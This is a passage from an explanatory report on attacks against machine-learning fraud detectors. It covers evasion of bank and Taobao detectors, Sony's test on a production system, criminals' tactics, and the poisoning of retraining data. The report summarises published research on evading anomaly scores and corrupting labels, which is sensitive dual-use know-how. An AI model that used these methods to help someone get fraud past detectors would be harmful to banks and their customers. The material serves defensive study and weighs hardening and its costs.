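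The same paper describes a group of 374 payment histories, most of which show attempts to get past risk controls. After a refusal, the people making these payments usually tried again at the same merchant, typically within five minutes. Retrying like this is much cruder than calculating how each payment affects a customer's 30-day average.

### Hiding in BankSealer's ranking

A bank that can't stop disguised frauds from looking fairly normal may still find them by checking more transfers. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, measured how many more, using an attacker who knew how BankSealer worked. BankSealer's anomaly score adds up how unusual each feature of a transfer is for the customer:

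anomaly = Σ wᵢ × log(1 / fᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight that analysts give to feature i, and fᵢ is how often the new transfer's value for that feature appeared in the customer's past transfers, divided by how often the most common value appeared. If eight of ten past transfers were below €100 and two were between €100 and €500, f is 1 for the lower range and 0.25 for the higher. The amount of a new transfer then adds nothing to the score if it is in the lower range, and 1.39 times the weight if it is in the higher.

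BankSealer multiplies a transfer's anomaly score by its amount to get its risk. A €1,000 transfer with an anomaly score of 1 therefore ranks above a €100 transfer with a score of 6. A thief can lower the risk of a transfer to a suspicious new recipient by taking less money.

A separate part of BankSealer limits the total amount and the number of transfers per day and per month. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies. The simulated attacker chose amounts and times to steal as much as possible within these limits. It also had to stay below a target position in the risk ranking, either the middle or the bottom of the top quarter.

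The researchers used 718,927 real transfers and added the disguised frauds to the final month. When the attacker submitted only about 100 frauds, analysts who checked the top 1% of the ranking would have found 19% to 20% of the frauds, and those who checked the top 5% would have found them all. The frauds ranked much higher than the attacker intended, perhaps because the attacker estimated each customer's habits from one month of data, while the bank had seven months.

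The bank's analysts could check between 1% and 5% of transfers, so finding every fraud would have taken all their capacity. They would have examined between 12 and 19 genuine transfers for each fraud. These results cover only customers with enough history to build a reliable profile. When the other customers were included, the top 1% of transfers contained 5% to 8% of the frauds, and analysts would have had to check the top 11% to find every fraud.

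When the attacker submitted all the disguised frauds, about 10,000, the top 1% of the ranking contained only 3% to 4% of them. But 82% to 90% of the transfers in that top 1% were fraudulent, so most of the frauds were missed because analysts could check too few transfers, not because the ranking was poor. A bank that saw this much fraud at the top of its list would have a strong reason to bring in more staff or tighten its controls temporarily.

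Carminati and colleagues also compared BankSealer's separate profile for each customer with a single profile for the whole bank. With separate profiles, the top 1% contained 45% of undisguised frauds sent from the victim's own device to a domestic account, compared with 18% with the shared profile. Separate profiles also make more work for the thief, who has to calculate new limits for every victim, whereas one calculation would be enough with a shared profile.

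### Which customers are easiest to imitate

Separate profiles protect some customers better than others. Suppose one customer sends €900, €1,000 and €1,100 over three months, and another sends €200, €800 and €2,000. Both average €1,000 a month. If a bank sets each customer's monthly limit at their average plus one standard deviation, the steady customer's limit is about €1,080 and the irregular customer's is about €1,750. In a month when each customer sends €1,000, a thief could send about nine times as much from the irregular customer's account without exceeding the limit.

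In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether a thief could identify such customers in advance. They used purchases on an online shopping platform from 2010 to 2012, limited to 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases each. They inserted simulated frauds into these customers' histories, measured how much money got past a surrogate model, and trained a second model to predict this amount from a customer's usual behaviour. They then simulated attacks on the 100 customers with the highest predicted amounts and compared the results with attacks on randomly chosen customers.

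For purchases with random details, choosing the victims raised the share of undetected frauds from 24% to 38% and the average amount stolen per customer from €215 to €574. For purchases optimised to delay detection, the undetected share rose only from 93% to 99%, because the detector already missed nearly all of them. In these comparisons, the thief had data on 1,921 customers. With data on only 320, choosing the victims raised the undetected share for random purchases to between 29% and 32%.

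The optimised purchases relied on gradients, the approach that did poorly against a random forest in Milan. The target model learned what normal purchases look like without any examples of fraud, and may have been much easier to fool. The high success rates therefore don't show that the method would defeat a bank's detector trained on known frauds.

The most vulnerable customers tended to make large, infrequent purchases of widely varying amounts. A firm can calculate the same predictions from its own records, and Doytshman and colleagues suggest giving these customers a lower threshold or an extra check. A lower threshold could cause many false positives, because these customers' genuine payments also look unusual. An extra check is therefore safer for customers who make large purchases and whose business the firm would least like to lose.

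## Attacks tried on detectors in commercial use

Apart from the work on BankSealer, the attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had built or trained themselves. Two other teams have published attacks on detectors that companies were using at the time. One attacked Taobao's detector of fake purchases, and the other, at Sony, tested a production system it did not name. Reports of criminals' attacks on such detectors are much less detailed, and most describe simpler methods.

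### Fake sales on Taobao

When a Taobao seller pays for fake purchases to raise a product's ranking, nobody steals money and no cardholder complains, so Taobao can't rely on chargebacks to identify the fake purchases.

Taobao's detector is a neural network that gives each purchase a fraud score between 0 and 1. Its inputs include x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the number of browsing and basket records that the buyer left in each product category over the past 30 days. Guo and colleagues looked for the extra records that would lower the score most:

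minimise f(x + δ), where every δᵢ is 0, 1, 2, … and δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ q

Here f is the detector's score, δᵢ is the number of records added in category i, and q is the total number the attacker is willing to add. This is a discrete optimisation problem because the attacker can add only whole records, whereas an attack on a photograph can darken a pixel very slightly. There are also too many combinations to try them all. With a hypothetical 100 categories, there are about 43 trillion ways to distribute ten extra records.

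The researchers' search method, Augmented Iterative Search, builds the disguise one record at a time. It tries an extra record in each category and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It also checks whether removing an earlier addition or moving it to another category would help, because a record that was useful at first may not be useful after others are added. A second method, R3, first allows fractions of a record and uses the model's gradient to find a good answer, then rounds it to whole numbers.

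Guo and colleagues class the search as a black-box attack because it needs only the model's scores. This is a generous use of the term, because a seller has no obvious way to see those scores, and adding 20 records with 100 categories to choose from would take at least 2,000 of them for a single purchase. The researchers could get the scores because they had the deployed model. They ran their attacks on recorded purchases, so they did not test whether a disguised purchase would pass on the live site.

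### What a few extra records achieved

The test data contained 300,000 purchases made over five days, about one in 31 of them fake. The researchers measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold. A perfect detector would score 1, and one that ranked these purchases at random would score about 0.03.

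The table shows the results of the iterative search. The last two columns give the share of fakes that the attack turned from caught to missed, for the original model at the threshold Taobao's team uses. Precision equals recall at that threshold, so the detector flags one genuine purchase for every fake it misses.

| Extra records allowed | Average precision, original model | Average precision after adversarial training | Newly missed fakes, buyer had no records | Newly missed fakes, buyer had records |
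|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.726 | 0.880 | 19% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.434 | 0.876 | 85% | 54% |
| 30 | 0.238 | 0.875 | 98% | 66% |

The fakes with some records had 377 on average, so adding 20 increased that by only about 5%. The attack worked even better on buyers with no records, probably because an empty history had been one of the clearest signs of a fake.

The lowest average precision, 0.205, came from R3 under a different limit. In that test, the square root of the sum of the squared additions could not exceed 6. This limit allows up to 36 extra records if each is in a different category, but only six if all are in the same one.

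These results are for the worst case, in which sellers disguise their fakes with additions calculated from Taobao's own model. Sellers using a surrogate model would probably do less well, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

### Training the detector on disguised fakes

The researchers then hardened the model with adversarial training, adding a disguised copy of each fake every time the model trained on it.

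Training used 30,000 batches of 500 purchases, about half of them fake, so it required some 7.5 million copies. The iterative search takes more than two minutes to disguise one purchase, so making the copies one after another would have taken over 30 years. The researchers instead used a faster gradient method that takes about a tenth of a second per purchase, or about ten days for all the copies.

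The hardened model's average precision stayed at 0.859 or above under every attack tested. Some of these attacks added as many as 50 records, although the copies used in training had at most about 30. On unaltered purchases the model scored 0.890, almost the same as before hardening. Taobao has used the training method for its deployed detector since November 2018, when it was preparing for Double 11, China's largest annual online sale.

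Average precision rose to 0.902 under one of the simplest attacks. The researchers had disguised only fakes, not genuine purchases, during training, so the model may have learned to treat some kinds of added records as suspicious.

This is a strong result against one type of attack. Every attack tested added records to the same set of inputs. A seller who knew about the new model could try something else, such as hiring buyers with long, genuine shopping histories. Guo and colleagues do not report how sellers responded or whether fake purchases fell after Taobao began using the method.

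### Scripts that imitate shoppers

The Taobao study also reproduces part of a program from a mobile app that a fake-sales service used. The program dragged and scrolled as a person might, and it sometimes opened an unrelated item and returned to the list before visiting the one it was meant to promote. Other services hired people to chat with the merchant before buying. According to Taobao's experts, such services could generate around 200,000 visits a day and promote more than 1,000 items.

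Most fake purchases were much cruder. Buyers with no records in the previous month made 66.8% of the fake purchases and 3.9% of the genuine ones. The experts attributed these fakes to large numbers of cheap bots.

Even with such a large difference, blocking every buyer without records would not be a good rule by itself. With 30 genuine purchases for every fake, the rule would catch two-thirds of the fakes but block about 1.75 genuine purchases for each fake it caught, a precision of only 36%.

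The fake buyers who did leave records tended to leave more than genuine buyers did. They averaged 377, compared with 208 for genuine buyers who had any, and 39% of them had more than 300, compared with 18% of genuine buyers. The scripts therefore made fake buyers look active but didn't match the habits of ordinary shoppers. However, the figures may exclude the best imitators, because Taobao could count only the fakes it had recognised.

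### How Sony's researchers adapted image attacks

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes three changes that made standard attacks on image models work on a fraud detector. Sony's researchers developed the changes on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as frauds. Their XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 risky applications in the test data, and the attacks had to alter each one until the model accepted it.

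The researchers first had to correct the threshold in the attack software. Standard attack software stops when the score falls below 0.5, the point at which an image classifier would choose the other label. Fraud is rare, so detectors usually have much lower thresholds. In this test the threshold was 0.192, so the software could stop at a score of 0.45 and report a success while the model still rejected the application. All the attacks failed with the standard setting, and all of them succeeded once the researchers corrected it. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's bank account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

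Many of these successful attacks would have been impossible in practice. With one attack method, 87% of the altered values were invalid, such as a value between yes and no in a yes-or-no field. The researchers therefore made the software correct invalid values at every step. They also locked fields they assumed an applicant couldn't change, including age and credit history. The attacks still succeeded every time. *FraudBench* (2026), a later test protocol for fraud models, also distinguishes correcting invalid values at every step from discarding impossible results at the end.

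The last change steered the attacks away from fields that reviewers usually check by giving those fields extra weight when measuring how much an attack altered an application. The 64% reduction mentioned earlier came from the method that had altered the largest number of these fields, about seven per application. Another method had altered only about two before the change, and its total fell by 16%.

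### Sony's test on a production system

The loan experiments let the attacker test changes on the target model itself. For a more realistic test, Sony's researchers built a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to a system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction. If the changes had raised or lowered the scores at random, only about 22 would have fallen, so changes that worked on the surrogate generally worked on the real model too.

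A lower score was usually not enough for automatic acceptance. The system accepted six of the 44 attempts (13.6%) without sending them to a human reviewer. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%. An attacker might therefore need four to 16 attempts for each success, and could lose a stolen card or an account with every failure.

The fall in attack success from 100% in the laboratory to 13.6% is consistent with tests cited in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). In those tests, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But Sony's researchers thought they could improve on their result by pushing the surrogate's score further below the threshold before submitting a transaction.

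Sony withheld all other details because it considered them too dangerous to publish. Readers therefore can't tell what kind of transaction the system checked, how similar the surrogate's training data were to the system's own, or how the researchers chose the 44 cases. They also can't tell whether the system would have stopped all six accepted transactions in their original form. If it would have accepted some of them anyway, the attack's true success rate was below 13.6%. The rate could also be higher, because reviewers may have approved some of the remaining 38.

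### Criminals who change tactics

In both studies, researchers carried out the attacks. The strength of evidence about criminals depends on whether it shows that they changed tactics, probed a detector to learn what it accepts, or calculated an input to get past it.

There is plenty of evidence that criminals change tactics. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes phishing's prominence as a direct adaptation to the EU's move to two-factor authentication. A stolen password is no longer enough, so criminals trick customers into helping them pass the second check.

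Criminals also use residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary household's internet connection, so the bank sees a normal home IP address. This would defeat a rule that treats mainly foreign connections as suspicious, such as the one the bank's analysts had set up in BankSealer.

Some criminals get past identity checks by renting phone numbers. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a service with 40,000 SIM cards, linked to phone numbers registered to people from over 80 countries. Europol reports that the service's customers created more than 49 million online accounts. Requiring a phone number for each account does little to stop customers of such a service from opening several accounts on the same platform.

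Banks and retailers have helped the non-profit research organisation MITRE to catalogue how criminals commit fraud. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) reports that the catalogue draws on real incidents and that its contributors include JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds Banking Group. One category covers actions that criminals take to avoid detection, and another covers what they do between gaining access and carrying out the fraud, such as preparing an account.

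Other sources take it as fact that fraudsters adapt, but don't document particular cases. Amazon uses *FraudFox* on real orders and designed it assuming that fraudsters will adapt to its past decisions. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them* (2026) reports that criminals can now assemble attacks from commercially packaged software and alter them faster than banks can respond. This is plausible, but the article presents the view of a company that sells fraud detection tools.

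Most of these tactics get round a check on identity, location or phone number. They do not show that the criminals know how a model combines its inputs. The Taobao scripts are better evidence of such knowledge, because they changed the browsing records from which the model calculates its score. But whoever wrote them may simply have guessed that a buyer who browses looks more genuine than one who doesn't.

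### Criminals who probe a detector

Card testing is the best-documented form of probing, but testers learn about the detector only incidentally. Retrying a refused payment, as people in Antom's data did, also reveals little about how a control works.

The regulator's account of the Tesco Bank attack does not describe the attackers studying the bank's fraud scores. Visa's finding about AI agents that test payment controls is more relevant, but it is too general to show how much the agents learned about any particular model.

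A firm could get stronger evidence from its own logs. Suppose someone uses one device to attempt 30 payments with different cards, changing only the amount at first and then only the hour. Ordinary customers don't behave like this, and neither does a thief who only wants to know which cards are active. If a group of frauds followed with the most successful combination of amount and hour, the firm would have good reason to conclude that someone had studied its detector.

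### Have criminals calculated their way past a detector?

There is no comparable evidence that criminals calculate inputs to fool payment models. Europol's chapter on online fraud describes no such method. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that there was abundant evidence of attackers using simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They concluded that this was why security staff had not prioritised defences against computed attacks.

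*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the conclusion for systems that detect intruders on computer networks, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds no independent evidence.

Raff and colleagues examined supposed real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They checked whether each had happened outside academic research and whether someone had intended harm. Many cases did not meet both criteria. Some were laboratory experiments, and in others researchers had found a weakness and reported it to the company, with no confirmed use by criminals.

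Two ATLAS cases are closer to financial crime. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of an ATLAS record, describes adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing-page detector. The pages were made to steal login details, so the intent was criminal. But we can't tell from an altered page in a log alone how its maker chose the alterations.

PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes the other case. Criminals fed a generated video to a facial recognition service to impersonate a victim in a tax system, then sent invoices to supposed clients. This was a real attack on a learned model, carried out for money, but the model checked identities and did not score transactions.

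Criminals may have little reason to calculate adversarial inputs if an easier method works. Raff and colleagues give the example of malware authors, who can get past antivirus software with cheap, widely available tools that disguise a program's contents. An even simpler option for a payment fraudster is to persuade the customer to make the transfer, so that it comes from the right person, on their usual device, with the correct code.

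One weakness of this evidence is that most of the discussion is about gradients, which a criminal doesn't need to calculate an attack. The iterative search on Taobao used only scores, the Milan group's attacker discarded transfers that a surrogate model flagged, and FRAUD-RLA learned from approvals and refusals. Raff and colleagues themselves class evasion attacks as realistic when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model.

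Much of the evidence is also old. In 2022, building a surrogate and searching for successful inputs required a fairly skilled programmer. Europol reports that criminal networks now use AI to help with coding, and it expects the threat to grow considerably with AI agents that carry out parts of a fraud by themselves. Criminals rarely did these calculations when they were difficult, but that is weak evidence about what they will do now that the calculations are easier.

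### Adaptation or ordinary drift?

A firm may not recognise an attack on its detector, because the patterns of fraud and honest spending change all the time. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer. A new data breach may supply cards from a different country, or a popular product may attract thieves who had never used the shop. Either change could reduce the detector's recall even if no attacker had studied the detector.

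Sony's researchers use "concept drift" to describe how fraudsters constantly invent new ways to fool a detector. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which proposes a tamper-proof record of fraud decisions, also counts fraudsters' adaptation to detectors as drift, but treats carefully crafted inputs as a separate problem. A firm that uses the term this way and records a fall in recall as "drift" has not established whether criminals caused it.

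The detector's decisions can also make fraudsters appear to have adapted when they haven't. Suppose a shop suffers 100 frauds a week, 60 on orders above $200 and 40 on smaller ones. It then refuses all orders above $200. If no fraudster changes anything, the shop will record only the 40 smaller frauds the next week. The average successful fraud will be smaller only because the shop has blocked the larger ones.

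The number of smaller frauds is more informative than their share. If the 60 fraudsters who had placed larger orders all switched to smaller ones, the number of frauds below $200 would rise from 40 to 100 a week. But a new batch of stolen cards could cause the same rise. The shop could check whether small frauds had also risen at similar shops that had not introduced the limit. If they had, the new cards would be the more likely cause.

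The shop would also want to know how many fraudsters were still trying to place large orders, but it can rarely confirm whether a refused order was fraudulent.

A calculated attack would be even harder to recognise. If a program works out that a detector will accept an $87 order at three in the afternoon, the firm sees an ordinary-looking order and, some weeks later, a chargeback. Nothing in the order shows whether the thief calculated the amount or chose it by chance. To tell the difference, the firm would need other evidence, such as a long series of systematic attempts or the software itself. Taobao's experts could be confident about the shopper-imitating scripts because they had the code.

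### Why firms stay silent

Firms that discover an attack have strong reasons to keep it secret. A detailed account would help other criminals repeat the attack before the firm fixed the weakness, and could worry customers.

Commercial testing is just as private. HiddenLayer, a company that tests the security of AI systems, describes assessing the fraud models of a financial firm with more than 50 million users. The firm, which HiddenLayer does not name, hired it to find ways criminals could get past the models.

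Outsiders can seldom study attacks on commercial fraud detectors. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it, and Raff and colleagues report that researchers found a way past Cylance's product by doing so. But a bank's fraud detector runs on the bank's own computers, and testing it without permission would mean attempting fraud. EU law requires banks to report incidents, but the reports go to supervisors rather than the public. The public knows how the Tesco Bank attack developed because the regulator fined the bank and published its findings.

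Firms do share some information privately, but MITRE notes that differences in their detection methods make it less useful. A foreword to MITRE's full description of the framework (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a common way to describe fraud. One bank might record an incident as an account takeover while another records the same method as a suspicious transfer, and neither would notice that the same group was responsible.

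The new catalogue should help with this, but it may miss calculated attacks. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, under its design rules, a firm must be able to see a technique's effects during the incident, and each entry must describe what the criminal does, not the tools involved. These rules suit a catalogue that investigators use every day. But if a criminal used a program to choose an ordinary-looking amount and time, investigators would see only an ordinary-looking payment, so the method might never get an entry.

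## Corrupting the data used for retraining

When a detector accepts a fraudulent payment, the firm counts it as genuine until somebody reports it, and may train the next version of the detector on that wrong label. In a poisoning attack, criminals exploit this by getting small frauds accepted so that later versions will accept larger ones.

### The retraining loop

Firms have to retrain their detectors because fraud and honest spending both change. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, lists holidays, buying a car and the birth of a child as events that change how customers spend. Constant retraining takes a lot of computing, but a detector performs badly if the bank rarely retrains it.

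To keep up, a bank has to train on recent payments before it knows which of them were frauds. Suppose it retrains its detector every week:

1. On 2 March, a thief sends €300 from a customer's account to a new recipient, and the detector accepts the transfer.
2. On 8 March, the bank retrains the detector. Nobody has complained about the transfer, so the bank labels it as genuine.
3. On 10 March, the thief sends €500 to the same recipient. The customer now appears to have paid this recipient before, and the new model's training data include a similar theft marked as genuine.
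4. The thief continues, taking a little more after each retraining.
5. On 6 April, the customer reads a bank statement and complains. The bank relabels all the transfers as fraud.
6. On 12 April, the bank retrains the detector with the correct labels.

By then, the bank has trained five versions of the detector with the first theft labeled as a genuine transaction. If the customer never notices a small theft, its label is never corrected.

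Missed frauds cause the same problem even when no one is trying to corrupt the data. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and detects 800. If customers take 30 days to report each of the other 200, the bank's records always contain 6,000 unreported frauds, or 20% of all frauds from the last 30 days. If adaptive attackers cut recall to 30%, that share rises to 70%, so the training data get worse when the bank most needs good data.

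Banks may also give recent payments more weight in training. In the Milan experiments, a six-month-old transfer counts 37% as much as a new one. This helps the detector follow customers' changing habits, but the newest labels are the least reliable.

### What a firm never learns about blocked payments

A missed fraud gets the right label once someone complains, but a wrongly blocked payment rarely gets one. Suppose the headphone shop blocks 1,000 orders a week from customers of one mobile network, and 900 of them are genuine. If it labels all 1,000 as fraud, the next model will score orders from that network as even riskier. If it leaves them out of the training data, the next model will have few recent examples from that network. Either way, the shop doesn't find out that most of the orders it blocks are genuine.

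The control group that Tax and colleagues discuss can fill this gap, but it costs money. Suppose the shop's detector flags 800 frauds and 999 genuine orders in a million, and the shop approves a random 5% of these flagged orders, letting through about 40 frauds and 50 genuine orders. The frauds cost $3,800, but the shop avoids $1,500 in losses from refusing good customers, so the net cost is $2,300.

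In return, the shop learns that about 56% of the orders it flags are genuine, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many orders and cost $9,200. For the bank, whose frauds cost $1,000 each, even the 5% sample would cost about $39,500.

The shop can reduce the cost by sampling mainly orders just above its threshold. Approving an order with a 30% chance of being fraudulent costs it $7.50 on average, compared with almost $89 for an order with a 95% chance. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it trains the model. For example, if it approves one in ten orders of some kind, each approved order has to count as ten.

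A control group will sometimes let a persistent fraudster through by chance. It also does little against poisoning, because the misleading examples come from payments that the detector accepts anyway.

### The Milan poisoning study

In 2023, Paladini and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of poisoning attacks on fraud detectors. They used real transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker trained a surrogate model on 583,920 transfers from 2012 and 2013, and the researchers trained and attacked six detectors on 470,950 from 2014 and 2015. The data contained few real frauds, so they added synthetic ones to bring the share of fraud to about 1%.

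The simulated attacker had access to the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers for up to eight weeks. The attacker began with transfers that resembled each customer's own and submitted only those that the surrogate accepted, about one in ten. If the detector flagged any of them, the bank locked the account and the theft from that customer ended. Otherwise, the attacker waited for the next retraining and then tried more and larger transfers.

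The researchers tested three plans that differed in how quickly the thefts grew. They retrained the detectors every week or every two weeks. The attacker again had black-box, gray-box or white-box knowledge, and only the black-box attacker did not know the retraining schedule.

The table shows the black-box attacker's results, averaged over the three plans, against detectors that the bank retrained every two weeks. The second column gives the share of genuine transfers that each detector flagged before the attack. A victim counts as protected if the detector flagged at least one of the thief's transfers. The support vector machine separates frauds from genuine transfers with a single straight boundary.

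| Detector | False-positive rate | Stolen | Victims protected | Stolen, with defence | Victims protected, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €290,800 | 61% | €25,000 | 97% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €266,800 | 59% | €113,900 | 81% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,500 | 63% | €63,000 | 90% |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €186,700 | 71% | €1,300 | 99% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €54,700 | 89% | €3,800 | 99% |
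| Active learning | 9.4% | €52,800 | 85% | €49,500 | 87% |

Without the defence, the attacker always stole less against detectors that flagged more genuine transfers. The random forest and the active-learning detector may have done well because they were stricter, rather than because their design resists poisoning. A bank whose staff can check only 1% of transfers would have to run any of these detectors at a much higher threshold, and would probably lose more.

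As in the group's earlier evasion study, knowing the features gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The white-box attacker was far more dangerous, taking between €213,000 and €1.03 million without triggering any alerts.

### Why the thefts grew

Frauds that a detector accepts can make later ones easier by moving its decision boundary, the line between the payments it accepts and those it flags. Suppose a detector flags transfers above €1,000 to new recipients. If several thefts of €900 enter the training data as genuine, retraining might raise the boundary to €1,200. The thief can then take €1,150, and the boundary may move again at the next retraining.

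Fraudulent transfers that the bank accepts also change the victim's transaction history, even if the bank never retrains its detector. The recipient is no longer new and the victim's average transfer is larger, so the next theft looks less unusual.

Paladini and colleagues did not test a detector without retraining, so their results can't separate the effect of retraining on corrupted data from the effect of the changed histories. The changed histories may have mattered more. In the black-box and gray-box tests, only 55 to 114 frauds on average entered a data set of about 476,000 transfers, which seems very few to shift a model that covers every customer. Weekly and two-weekly retraining also gave similar results in most tests, although more frequent retraining might be expected to help an attacker who depends on it. The clearest exception was the white-box attack on the neural network, which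 took €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with two-weekly.

If customers' histories are the main problem, a bank could leave transfers to new recipients out of each customer's averages for the first month or so. But a customer who had just started paying a new landlord would then look unusual for longer.

### Training on disguised frauds in advance

The researchers' defence is a form of adversarial training that tries to stop the first theft from each customer. Before each retraining, the bank copies some genuine transfers and keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate. It changes the details a thief usually can't match, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It then runs a preliminary version of the detector on these artificial frauds. In the training data, it replaces the originals with the frauds the detector fails to catch, labelled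 as fraud.

The defence cut the black-box attacker's average takings by 75% to 99% for four of the six detectors. It helped the neural network less and the active-learning detector hardly at all. Under the most cautious plan, the attacker stole 32% more from the active-learning detector with the defence than without it. Against the white-box attacker, the defence reduced average losses by 24% to 76%, but the detectors still raised almost no alerts.

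False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. For a bank that flags 5% of genuine transfers, this means blocking another 6,700 to 41,300 per million. If each one costs the bank $10, it would have to stop 67 to 413 more frauds of $1,000 to recover the cost. That could be worthwhile during an attack, but it is a lot to pay for protection if no attack comes.

The defence was weaker once a theft had got through. With the defence in place, the most aggressive black-box plan against the support vector machine stole 91% less in total, but the weekly growth in thefts rose from 105% to 204%. The white-box attacker knew about the defence but still used the original method, so the study didn't test the defence against a new attack designed to get around it.

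Two other defences did not help consistently. Removing unusual transfers from the training data failed because the thefts resembled the customers' own transfers. When the researchers tried adversarial training designed for images on the neural network, the black-box attacker stole 13% more than with no defence.

### A stronger attack on fewer victims

Ventura had already improved on an earlier thesis by Monti, one of the 2023 study's co-authors. Ventura's simulated attacker could imitate more details of a transfer, including the victim's internet connection, and used a stronger surrogate that combined 20 versions of a model. Over eight weeks, the attacker targeted 15 customers, 11 of whom mostly sent money within Italy.

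Under the cautious plan, the white-box attacker took between €5.6 million and €11.3 million from the 11 domestic customers when the bank retrained weekly, and between €1 million and €2.7 million when it retrained every two weeks. The difference is partly due to the simulation's design, because the attacker raised the amounts after each retraining and weekly retraining gave it twice as many chances to do so.

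Frequent retraining looks less harmful in the gray-box results. Although the attacker took at most €2.3 million with weekly retraining and at most €1.5 million with retraining every two weeks, seven of the eight detectors protected more of the domestic victims when the bank retrained them weekly.

These totals are far too high to use as forecasts. In one white-box test, the attacker took €45 million from the 11 customers, or more than €4 million each. The method based the amounts on customers' past transfers and did not check how much money they had. Most of Ventura's detectors were also more lenient than those in the 2023 study, flagging about 1% to 2% of genuine transfers. The support vector machine flagged almost 18% and often allowed the smallest losses.

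The four customers who mostly sent money abroad were much harder to steal from. With weekly retraining, the black-box attacker using the cautious plan took between €491,000 and €1.7 million from the domestic customers, but at most €57,000 from these four. Two of the eight detectors accepted none of the frauds against these four customers. Ventura attributes the difference to the greater suspicion that foreign transfers attract.

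### How long victims would stay silent

The attack requires few victims, but the attacker must have continuous access to their accounts for weeks without their noticing. Paladini and colleagues assume that only the detector can protect a customer, so nobody in the simulation reports missing money during the eight weeks.

This assumption favours the attacker considerably. Suppose the amount stolen from a customer doubles every week, which is about how quickly the thefts grew under the most aggressive plan against the neural network. The thief takes €100 in the first week and €12,800 in the eighth, or €25,500 in total. If the customer complains after four weeks, the thief gets only €1,500, which is 6% of that total. A poisoner therefore has to choose between small thefts that customers may overlook and larger ones that they are likely to report.

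A bank could prevent most poisoning by training only on payments old enough for customers to have reported any fraud, but waiting is expensive when fraud changes. Suppose criminals start committing a new kind of fraud ten times a day, stealing $1,000 each time. The detector catches 20% of these frauds until the bank trains it on confirmed examples, and 80% afterwards. Each day of delay then costs the bank $6,000. If it waits 60 days instead of a week, it loses an extra $318,000, roughly as much as the black-box attacker got past the worst-performing detector in the 2023 study.

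The bank can avoid much of this drawback by training on confirmed frauds at once and delaying only the use of payments that it plans to label as genuine. But in December, the training data would then contain December's frauds and October's genuine payments, so the model might learn to treat Christmas shopping as a sign of fraud. The bank could reduce this risk by adding recent payments that are very unlikely to be fraudulent, such as rent paid to the same landlord for years.

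### Newer work and real cases

Recent research on poisoning has not modeled the delay more realistically. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%. The attack flipped 5% of the training labels, according to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance. A thief who can only submit payments can't do this, because the bank assigns the labels. The experiment better represents an attack by a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into the bank's systems.

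Another survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of training as a subject for future research and mentions fraud detection among the systems at risk. The Milan group had already simulated this kind of attack, but its simulation did not include customer complaints.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of criminals deliberately poisoning a payment detector. The closest known practice is the account nurturing described in Antom's paper, in which fraudsters make routine-looking payments. These payments may enter the training data as genuine, but the fraudsters may only be trying to make one account look trustworthy.

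A bank could look for poisoning in its own records. After a customer reports a series of thefts, it could check whether the amounts rose just after each retraining. It could also retrain an old version of the detector with corrected labels, leaving the customer's history unchanged, and run the original and retrained versions on the later thefts. If the retrained version caught thefts that the original missed, the wrong labels had probably weakened the detector, whether or not the thief intended it.

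## Hardening the model: how it is tested and what it costs

The Milan group's defence against poisoning is an example of hardening, which means changing a detector so that manipulated payments fool it less often. A firm can test whether hardening has worked by attacking its own model, but the result depends heavily on what the attacker can change in the test.

### Keeping the test attacks realistic

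*FraudBench* measures this effect by running the same attack on the same models under different rules. Its four public datasets contain European card payments from 2013, online payments, simulated card payments, and loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. For the loans, the models predict default rather than fraud. The models are a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression.

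The main attack follows the neural network's gradient for ten steps. It can change each input by at most 0.1, which for a numeric input such as the amount means a tenth of a standard deviation. The unconstrained version allows any values within that limit. The filtered version runs the same attack and then discards impossible records. The feasible version repairs the record after every step, so the search always continues from a record a customer could submit. Its strictest form also locks the fields an attacker can't influence, such as a borrower's record at a credit bureau.

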